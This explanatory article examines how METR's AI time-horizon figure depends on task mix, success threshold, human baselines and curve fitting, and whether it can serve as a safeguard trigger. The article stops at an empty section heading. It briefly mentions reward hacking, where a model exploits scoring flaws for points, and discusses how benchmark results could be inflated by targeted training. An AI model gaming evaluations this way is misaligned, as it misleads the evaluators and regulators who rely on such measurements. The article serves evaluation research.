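# How sensitive the AI time-horizon figure is to task mix, success threshold, human baselines and curve fitting, and whether it can trigger safeguards

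## How the time-horizon number is calculated

The time horizon measures AI ability in human working time. An AI model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since published figures for many leading models. Its plot of those figures against the models' release dates has become one of the best-known charts of AI progress.

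To calculate the time horizon, METR chooses a set of tasks, a success rate, a group of people whose working speed serves as the baseline, and a curve to fit to the results. Other reasonable choices would change the published number of hours. This is a minor problem in a chart, but a more serious one if a company or government makes new safety measures compulsory once a model passes a set number of hours, such as forty.

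### The missing unit

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of problems a model solves, which means little outside that benchmark because 60% can be an excellent result on one test and a poor one on another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, identifies two other problems. Benchmark builders often choose problems because current models fail them, which skews any comparison with people. Models also master new benchmarks so quickly that no single benchmark can measure both GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025.

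Kwa and colleagues adapted item response theory, a standard technique in psychometrics, the science of mental testing. It puts test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale, so that a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Normally, statisticians estimate both ability and difficulty from the answers, and the resulting scale is arbitrary. Kwa and colleagues instead set each task's difficulty beforehand by timing how many minutes people took to do it, so ability is also measured in minutes.

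The substitution only makes sense if models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, which is broadly the case. In the original data, Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human completion time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rate. Tasks of the same length can still differ considerably in how often models complete them, and much of the uncertainty in the published figures comes from these differences.

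### The tasks

METR computes a horizon on a fixed collection of tasks, called a suite. In January, METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks (here called TH1) with TH1.1, which has 228. By METR's count, 157 of these come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people anywhere from a minute to about 30 hours. Another 66 are "software atomic actions" (SWAA), which are single steps of a programmer's work that take one to thirty seconds. The remaining five are from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. Nearly everything in the suite is software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

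One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes people about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, with only a few examples to show the conversion rules, takes just under an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor.

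METR groups similar tasks into families. TH1.1 has about 80 families, ranging in size from one task to twenty. A model that solves one data-conversion puzzle will probably solve others in the same family, so twenty tasks from one family provide much less information than twenty unrelated tasks. METR therefore gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. In a family of sixteen, each task gets a weight of a quarter, so the whole family counts as four tasks.

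METR also assigns each task a human time, which is how long a skilled person needs to complete it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals, called baseliners, to make timed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The human times for the remaining tasks are estimates.

### From runs to a curve

After collecting the human times, METR tests the AI model. A model on its own only produces text, so the evaluators connect it to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands, read the output and continue. They adjust this set-up on a small group of practice tasks, then start several independent runs on every task in the suite. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task. METR's web page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the number as six.

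Each run counts as either a pass or a fail. Many tasks have a clearly correct answer. For tasks scored by degree, METR sets the passing score at human level. For HCAST tasks, this is the target score that the human baseliners were aiming for, and for RE-Bench, it is the average score that people reached in runs of seven to nine hours. Software then flags runs that may involve reward hacking, in which the model gets points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and several people decide whether to rescore them.

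What comes out is a table of well over a thousand passes and fails, each attached to a human time. METR summarises it with a success curve, which gives the model's probability of success at every task length:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is the task's human time. METR estimates the two unknowns, h and β, separately for each model. The natural logarithm, ln, turns equal multiplications into equal steps, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty. Without it, the longest tasks would dominate a scale that starts at one second. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and equals one half when x is zero.

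When a task's human time t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, x is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success, p/(1 − p), as (h/t) raised to the power β. Doubling the length of a task therefore halves the odds if β is 1 and cuts them to a quarter if β is 2.

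To find h and β, a computer searches for the pair of values that makes the observed passes and fails most probable. In symbols, it maximises the sum, over all tasks, of

w × (S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p))

where w is the task's family weight, S is the share of runs that the model passed and p is the probability on the curve. A task adds little to the total when the curve gives it a low probability and the model nonetheless passes every run, or the reverse, so the search drifts towards curves that avoid such surprises. Other curves could do the same job, and some would give noticeably different hours.

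For example, METR's time horizons for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a running post on the forum LessWrong. The 50% figure gives h = 137 minutes. The 80% figure then determines the slope β. The horizon at any success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Setting this equal to 25 minutes gives a β of about 0.8.

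For a 30-minute task, the logarithms of 137 and 30 are 4.92 and 3.40, a difference of 1.52. Multiplying that by 0.8 gives about 1.22, and σ(1.22) is 0.77, so GPT-5's predicted chance of success is about 77%. For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes, the difference is −1.25, the product is −1.00, and the predicted chance is about 27%. The predicted success rate falls by only fifty percentage points when the task is sixteen times as long, and a model with a horizon of a little over two hours should still complete about one eight-hour task in four.

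### The confidence interval

METR publishes each horizon with a 95% confidence interval because its suite is a sample of the tasks it might have used, and a different sample would have given a different number. Building hundreds of new suites to measure this variation is impractical, so METR estimates it by making simulated suites from the tasks in its existing one.

The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap. For TH1.1, a program draws about 80 task families at random, with replacement, from the 80 or so in the suite, so some families appear two or three times and, on average, a little over a third don't appear at all. Within each drawn family the program draws tasks the same way, and within each task it draws runs. It then recalculates the weights, fits a new curve to the resampled data and records where the curve crosses 50%. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The interval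 runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results. The program draws whole families first because drawing single tasks would count near-copies as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

The intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a later note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors asked readers to take that range at face value and said he had no idea whether the "true" figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He wrote that the error had historically been about a factor of two in each direction and grew as models neared the top of the task suite.

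The resampling behind the interval varies the tasks and runs but treats every human time as exact, although some are averages of very few attempts and others are guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty about human times in the calculation and found that the intervals widened by a modest 14%. This correction covers only random error. A systematic error in the human times, such as from baseliners who are all slower than the workers a reader has in mind, would shift the horizon itself.

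### Published values

Kwa and colleagues estimated GPT-2's time horizon at two seconds. Six years later, GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. In February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours after a correction to the fitting code. These are working hours, which METR counts as 167 to a month, so 12 hours is a day and a half of work.

For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because the suite has few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses. The lopsided interval fits her explanation. When a resampled suite loses most of the long tasks that the model failed, few failures remain to lower the fitted curve at long task lengths, so it crosses the success threshold at a much longer task length.

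In May 2026 METR listed the next model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and added a notice to its chart: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder, gives the model's result as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and adds that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

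METR responded with TH2, a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented it on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reported that on this suite recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is approximate because most human times in TH2 are estimates, and GPT-5's 137 minutes was measured on a different suite, so the two results are not directly comparable.

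### Common misreadings

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, according to MIT Technology Review, people often misinterpret METR's chart because the measures behind it are complex. The time horizon is measured in the hours a task takes a human, and probably the most common mistake is to read it as the length of time a model can work unattended. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go code that a programmer would develop by trial and error. A model may therefore finish a 12-hour task in a few hours.

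A model cannot get a long time horizon by completing many short tasks in a row. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is one that people cannot easily split up, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes the next fault.

The 50% is also ambiguous. It could mean that a model always solves half of the tasks at its horizon and never solves the other half, or that it has an even chance on each task. Actual results fall between the two. METR found that on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone deciding whether to give a model a particular task can't learn from the horizon which of these groups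 the task falls into.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any job's eight-hour working day. The horizon describes software and closely related work, and models' abilities elsewhere can be far higher or lower. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. The human baseliners start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who may need two hours for something that a colleague who knows the project would finish much sooner. Where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, even a task like METR's may not be worth handing over until the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and the horizon at that success rate is much shorter than the headline figure.

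### Safeguard triggers

A safeguard trigger is a rule that obliges a developer or regulator to act once a measured capability reaches a stated level. The required action might be tighter security around the model, extra testing or a delay in its release. Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that many leading AI developers had committed to rules of this general kind, and some of the rules now contain numbers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one from the version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026. Under that rule, the company crosses a threshold when AI capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. That trigger uses a rate of progress, but a similar rule could use a time horizon, which has several advantages for a rule-maker.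 Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, says the measure puts AI capabilities into "interpretable units". A legislator who doesn't know what a 70% score on a coding benchmark implies has a fair idea of what an employee gets done in a week. The same scale covers every developer's models, and because the figure has climbed fairly steadily for years, a company can estimate when it will reach a given level and prepare the safeguards beforehand.

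## Which software tasks are in the suite

A rule that takes effect at a time horizon of forty hours has to specify the kind of work. METR's figures measure how well models do on one collection of software tasks, and the same model would get a different figure on another collection. An analyst at METR who reviewed the method in March 2026 considered the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of the statistical choices. It often changes the figure by a factor of two in either direction.

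### What the hours refer to

A task distribution is the population of tasks that a suite represents, including how common each kind of work is at each length. The success curve gives a single probability for all four-hour tasks, although no model is equally good at all of them. That probability is roughly the model's average success rate on those tasks, so it depends on the mix of work.

The same model can have different time horizons on suites with different task mixes. Suppose a model passes 70% of four-hour programming puzzles and 30% of four-hour security challenges. On a suite with equal numbers of each, it passes half of the four-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is about four hours. If puzzles make up three quarters of the suite, it passes 60% of the four-hour tasks. With a curve slope of 0.8, roughly GPT-5's, its horizon rises to about 6 hours 40 minutes. If security challenges make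 up three quarters instead, the horizon drops to about 2 hours 25 minutes.

Tasks also differ in how precisely they specify what to build. In March 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite, Cotra thought that AI agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on some extremely well-specified software projects. Her examples included writing a C compiler and porting a large game, which would take one person weeks or months. METR's tasks also have clear instructions, but they specify the result much less precisely.

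METR has never defined its population of tasks exactly. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 announcement of the revised suite, METR had published various principles for choosing tasks but expanded the pool without "rigid selection criteria". This limits what the confidence intervals can cover, because METR produces them by resampling its own 80 or so task families. The intervals show how far a horizon would move with other tasks of the same kinds, but they don't reflect kinds of task that METR never built, however common those are in real software work.

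### The January 2026 revision

METR changed the tasks between TH1 and TH1.1 and retested some of the same models, which made the update a natural experiment. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 others, taking the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The new tasks all came from HCAST and passed METR's quality checks only after the original study. Most of the tasks that METR removed or altered had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model score points without doing the task. METR changed the human time assigned to 26 of the altered tasks.

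It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 figures. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. Here are seven of the results, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The TH1 figures differ slightly from those METR first published.

| Model | 50% horizon on TH1 | 50% horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
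|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

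GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on TH1, and 61 times as long on TH1.1. Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank from a factor of 2.1 to 1.5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also became shorter, because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' horizons rose.

When METR revised the tasks, it also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the two effects, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 under Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78 and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. The differences had no consistent direction, although GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. When METR ran three models on the new suite with both programs, each model's two horizons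 differed by at most three minutes. METR attributed most of the revision's effect to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

GPT-4 provides a cleaner test because METR ran the March 2023 version on the new tasks with the old software rather than Inspect, before OpenAI withdrew the model. Its time horizon still fell by 35%, so Inspect can't have caused the drop.

### How one revision moves models in opposite directions

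METR fits each model's curve separately, and a task affects the curve most when the model's result is far from what the curve predicts. GPT-4 fails almost every task that takes a person several hours, as its curve predicts, so adding more of them hardly changes the curve. Adding half-hour tasks can change it a lot, because with a horizon of 5.4 minutes and a slope of 0.8, the curve predicts that GPT-4 will pass about 20% of them. If GPT-4 fails all the new ones, the curve will drop.

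GPT-5's TH1 curve, by contrast, gives it about a 27% chance on an eight-hour task, so passing half of the new eight-hour tasks would move its curve up. A single batch of new tasks could therefore lower GPT-4's time horizon and raise GPT-5's, if the short tasks are harder for AI than the old short ones and the long tasks are easier than the old long ones. METR thinks something like this happened, with the new tasks probably coming from "a slightly different distribution of difficulty".

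Fixing tasks can affect models' scores just as unevenly. If a scoring program rejects correct answers, fixing it raises the scores only of models that could already solve the task.

GPT-4's horizon was also in a range where difficulty barely changes with task length, so a few extra failures can shift the horizon a long way. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, which means that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for a model. Both versions of GPT-4 have horizons between three and nine minutes, so this sensitivity probably explains part of their steep fall.

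The new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, which gave METR some reassurance. Of the seven models above, only the November 2023 version of GPT-4 falls outside, at 3.6 minutes against an old lower limit of 4.0. But the intervals describe how far a horizon might move on an entirely new set of tasks, and about two thirds of TH1.1's tasks (155) came from TH1, 102 of them unchanged. With that much overlap, most of the estimates should stay inside the old intervals, and GPT-5's 55% rise is large for a partial revision.

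### Public and private tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks secret, because a test becomes worthless if a developer trains a model on the answers. The tasks and solutions are public for about 15% of TH1.1, namely one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. Each public task comes with a request not to train on it.

The analyst at METR recalculated every horizon without these 34 tasks. For most models, the 50% horizon moved up or down by 5% to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Leaving out the SWAA tasks, which make up more than a quarter of the suite, changes horizons by less than 10%. Those tasks take a few seconds each, and the models of interest pass nearly all of them regardless of their ability on long tasks.

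Almost all of Opus 4.6's drop comes from the five eight-hour RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 already passed every run on one of them. The scores on the other four show how much changed between two models released less than three months apart:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solving programming-contest problems in the language Rust | 25% | 100% |
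| Small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 could have achieved this result by having seen the answers, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. The analyst's simple checks also found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material. The result may instead reflect the model's skill at the type of problem in RE-Bench, where the goal is to get the best possible score on some measure. Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such problems on other tests too.

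The analyst concluded that the scores seem legitimate and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make the 12-hour figure reliable. If Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation problems, its horizon depends on how many of the suite's roughly eight-hour tasks happen to be of that kind. METR could defensibly have used only private tasks from the start, which would have made the published horizon about seven hours.

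### The thin middle of the first suite

*How to game the METR plot* appeared on LessWrong in December 2025, on the day METR released its figure for Opus 4.5. The essay pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of roughly one to four hours, and that TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range. People were using the chart to decide research priorities, compare Chinese models with American ones and predict when human-level AI would arrive, and the essay argued that 14 tasks were too few to support any of these uses.

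Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, give or take 15 percentage points, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon was that short because the model failed all six tasks that take two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The essay's author believed that most of the six were "capture the flag" contests, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The author suspected that Anthropic had held back from training its models on hacking because the skill is dangerous. If so, that decision shortened a figure that people read as a general measure of ability.

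If a model passes half of 14 tasks, each scored as pass or fail, the standard error of its pass rate is about 13 percentage points. With a slope of 0.8, a shift of that size doubles or halves the horizon. As a rough estimate, a 95% interval based on those 14 tasks alone would therefore extend by a factor of about four each way. METR's TH1 interval for GPT-5, from 68 to 281 minutes, extends by a factor of two each way.

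METR's interval is narrower because the calculation also uses the other tasks. With a logistic curve, a pass on a ten-minute task or a failure on a ten-hour one helps to locate the crossing point at two hours. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* had earlier recalculated the horizons using only tasks close to each length, which made the intervals somewhat wider but left the overall trend much the same. So the 14 tasks didn't entirely determine the figures for 2025, but the extra precision depends on the curve having the right shape.

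The essay also complained that the test is easy to train for. The paper describing HCAST lists the subject of every task, and in the range that mattered in 2025, most were security contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer could raise its model's horizon by buying training data on those subjects, since passing one or two more tasks makes a visible difference. The author did not accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. AI companies have commercial reasons to train on such work, and OpenAI had openly made some of these skills a priority for its Codex models. The author thought the chart was a poor guide to progress in other areas because it measures the skills developers are working hardest to improve.

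METR's check on private tasks could reveal a model that had learned particular published solutions, but not one trained on hundreds of similar security contests, because that model would do better on the private ones too. Whether that counts as cheating depends on how readers use the number, since they can take the improvement at face value as a measure of skill at security contests but not of general ability.

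One of the original paper's authors replied in the comments. He disagreed with some of the essay but said he had been planning to write his own piece about how people overrate the time horizon, and that the "limited number and distribution of tasks" was near the top of his list. Another METR employee, speaking personally, rejected the suggestion that the exponential trend is an artifact of the logistic curve.

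A reader tested the claim that human time predicts which tasks models fail by recalculating the correlation without the SWAA tasks. The share of the variation in models' average success that human time explains fell from 83% to 51%, although the slope of the line hardly changed. The paper's author answered that a narrower range of lengths always has this effect, and that in a suite of only 47-minute tasks, human time would explain nothing. METR had built the SWAA tasks partly to widen the range. The author is right about the statistics, and the trend in the data is real. But for tasks longer than a minute, about half of the variation comes from something other than length, which is why METR's choice of tasks matters so much.

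### Saturation

A suite is saturated when models solve so much of it that it no longer separates them. TH1.1 was close to this point within weeks of its release. METR had more than doubled the number of tasks of at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, which helped with Opus 4.5. The upper end of that model's confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But when METR added Opus 4.6 three weeks after the revision, the upper end of the new model's interval was 66 hours, about five and a half times the 12-hour estimate.

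Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that take people longer than eight hours. (METR's total of 31 also includes tasks of exactly eight hours.) Opus 4.6 solved 14 of Cotra's 19 at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

To estimate the 50% point reliably, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including some so hard that the model nearly always fails. The suite has dozens of tasks that hard for GPT-4 but hardly any for Opus 4.6, because no task takes a person more than about 30 hours. The figures in METR's March review imply a slope of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6, and on that curve the model still has about a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task. Beyond 30 hours, the curve is an extrapolation.

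The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.6's horizon is at least several hours, but very weak evidence about how much longer it might be. The suite contains tasks of around five hours, and the model's results on them make a much shorter horizon unlikely. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than double the length of the longest task, and it comes from resampled suites in which the few failures on long tasks carried little weight.

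Statistical choices that had little effect on earlier estimates also matter more when a model's horizon approaches the length of the suite's longest tasks. In March 2026 METR fixed an error in its curve-fitting code, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. In the reviewer's comparisons, Opus 4.6 was the model most sensitive to the choice of curve because the suite had the fewest tasks longer than its horizon.

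In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart saying that estimated horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. The upper limit of the interval around an estimate becomes unreliable well before the estimate itself reaches 16 hours, as had already happened with Opus 4.6. METR's page later listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon estimate. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity, and a full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

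Building longer tasks would help, but METR's record shows that this is slow. Of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, people had completed only five under timed conditions. The times for the other 26 were estimates. In March, Cotra expected her colleagues to struggle to build similar software tasks that could still measure the best models at the end of 2026. She guessed that the models' horizon on such tasks would exceed 100 hours by then, if it could be measured.

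### The November 2026 suite

Kinniment and colleagues presented the TH2 results as evidence about public models' abilities that could speed up AI research and development. Their paper's title says these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that besides the much longer tasks, METR added more open-ended ones and some that call for judgment.

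Faisal reported a working week, or roughly 40 hours, for recent models. No task in the old suite, TH1.1, is that long, so METR could not have tested that figure on it. The figure is also well inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that METR gave Opus 4.6, so nobody could have ruled out, from the old suite alone, that this February model was already at the level METR reported in November.

Cotra was talking about tasks like those in TH1.1 when she guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year. TH2 has a different mix of tasks, so her guess is not necessarily wrong, even though it looks too high next to a working week. More open-ended tasks would tend to shorten a model's horizon if models find them harder than other tasks of the same length. The January revision removed only 15 of TH1's 170 tasks, yet GPT-5's horizon changed by 55%. To tell how much of the difference between a TH1.1 figure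 and a TH2 figure comes from the models, a reader needs results for at least one model on both suites. Results for several models would be better, because the January changes did not affect all models equally.

In October, Fithian recommended reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a suite adds longer tasks. These plots show whether the time humans take on a task still tracks how hard it is for AI. METR's November report has an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics. Such checks matter more in TH2 because a week-long task may differ from an hour-long one in kind as well as length.

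Cotra explained that fewer real projects qualify as tasks get longer, because longer projects tend to be easier to divide and METR's definition excludes work that people can easily split into independent pieces. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one failing test, since each step depends on the one before. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, splits a little more easily, but its parts still affect one another. A month-long project can often be divided among several people, and many projects that take years of labour are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

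If long projects can be split into shorter tasks this way, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would need. A project that a team can split up would then count as much shorter than it does now, and a model's horizon would again change even though the model stayed the same.

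## Software tasks compared with other kinds of work

Most paid work is less tidy than METR's automatically scored software tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the original results, pointed out that models with near-perfect scores on short tasks still couldn't reliably do the job of a remote executive assistant. Models have improved a lot since then, but a suite with more office work would still give them different horizons from METR's software tasks, by an amount that depends on how uneven their abilities are.

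### One model with two horizons

Take an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours on software and 30 minutes on some other kind of work, such as operating office programs with a mouse. Both success curves have a slope of 0.8. An evaluator puts both kinds of task into one suite, in the same proportions at every length. The model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is then a weighted average of the two curves:

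p(t) = (1 − s) × σ(0.8 ln(720/t)) + s × σ(0.8 ln(30/t))

Here, s is the share of the suite made up of the weaker kind of work. The mixed 50% horizon is the t at which p(t) equals one half.

| Share of the weaker kind of work | Mixed 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| A tenth | about 9 h 30 min |
| A fifth | about 7 h 15 min |
| Half | about 2 h 27 min |
| Four fifths | about 50 min |
| All | 30 min |

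If software tasks and other tasks each make up half the mix, the combined time horizon is the geometric mean of the two separate horizons, because at that length the model's success rate is as far above 50% on software tasks as it is below 50% on the others. At the combined horizon of 2 hours 27 minutes, the model passes 78% of software tasks and 22% of the others, so the combined figure doesn't describe its ability at either kind of work.

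Mixing task types also flattens the curve of success rate against task length. On the half-and-half suite, the model's success rate falls only from 71% on 30-minute tasks to 29% on 12-hour ones. A single curve with a slope of 0.8 and the same midpoint would fall from 78% to 22%. A few extra failures change the time horizon more when the curve is flatter.

### Nine other benchmarks

The example assumes a 24-fold gap between the two kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimates how large such gaps really are. It uses nine existing benchmarks and reports no new experiments. METR chose benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and for which many leading models had public scores.

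For benchmarks that publish scores for single tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR fitted its usual success curve, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Other benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. For those, METR used the average slope from its own suite, where doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.8, and looked for the horizon that would produce the observed percentage.

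When METR tried this shortcut on its own suite, the results were usually within 25% of the full calculation and never off by a factor of two. The shortcut is less accurate when the borrowed slope is wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, success falls much more steeply with task length than on METR's tasks, so the shortcut greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a high overall score.

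The human times are also rougher than those for METR's own tasks. For a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, the times come from an estimate of how a contestant should divide 180 minutes among 15 questions. For OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer from screenshots, METR used the length of recorded demonstrations. It then divided by 0.72, the human success rate, because a task that people often fail is harder than its recorded time suggests.

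Even so, the results fell into clear groups. On programming, contest mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. METR's suite was in the middle of this group. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, and WebArena, a similar test that uses websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a model with a software horizon of 100 minutes would have a computer-use horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes.

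The growth rate on computer use was about the same as on software, so METR described computer use as roughly two years behind. This is consistent with the fifty-fold gap, which would take just under two years to close at one doubling every four months. Part of the gap may have had little to do with task length. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which a better tool could fix almost at once. Inaccurate clicks wouldn't explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models can read the structure of the page.

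Driving was the slow case. METR used a different method for Tesla's self-driving software and found a doubling time of about 20 months.

These levels are more than a year old, but the spread between them is still the best evidence of how much a horizon could depend on the kind of work. It probably understates the full range. METR expected horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and noted that the benchmarks hardly test the skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. People tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect quick progress, using tasks that are cheap to run and score. Developers can train models on such tasks more easily than on the rest of the same job.

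### When longer tasks are not harder

On some benchmarks METR couldn't calculate a meaningful horizon, because models did almost as well on the longer tasks as on the shorter ones. It excluded a benchmark if, for most models, doubling task length cut the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28.

Video understanding failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, which is implausibly long for a 2024 model. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real relationship between video length and success rate, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions with the relevant segments marked. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, and the confidence interval included zero.

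Length there means the running time of the video, and a person can skip through an hour of footage in a few minutes. METR found no benchmark with timed human attempts, so human working time might still predict success. However, METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task, and the same could be true of other work. A longer debugging job usually has more steps, each of which can go wrong, but a question about a two-hour film may need no more steps than one about a two-minute clip.

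Price was no better as a measure of task size. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to what the client had paid. METR found this surprising because the jobs closely resemble its own tasks.

Even within machine learning, two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons on 17 unusual machine-learning problems, each with five pass marks, from 25% to 95% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was 37.7 hours, three times its horizon on METR's suite. Other AI models guessed the human completion times behind that figure, and the benchmark's developer believes the guesses are too long. Rescaling the times to match his own estimates for three of the problems shortens the horizons by a factor of three to eight and brings them close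 to METR's.

Comparing pass marks depends less on this overall scale. When the developer fitted GPT-5's results separately for low and high marks, the high marks gave shorter horizons. He suggests that one problem may take hours of routine code to reach 50%, while another takes a clever idea and a short program to reach 95%. A person might need the same number of hours for both, but the model has a huge advantage on the routine code.

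### Human reviewers instead of automatic tests

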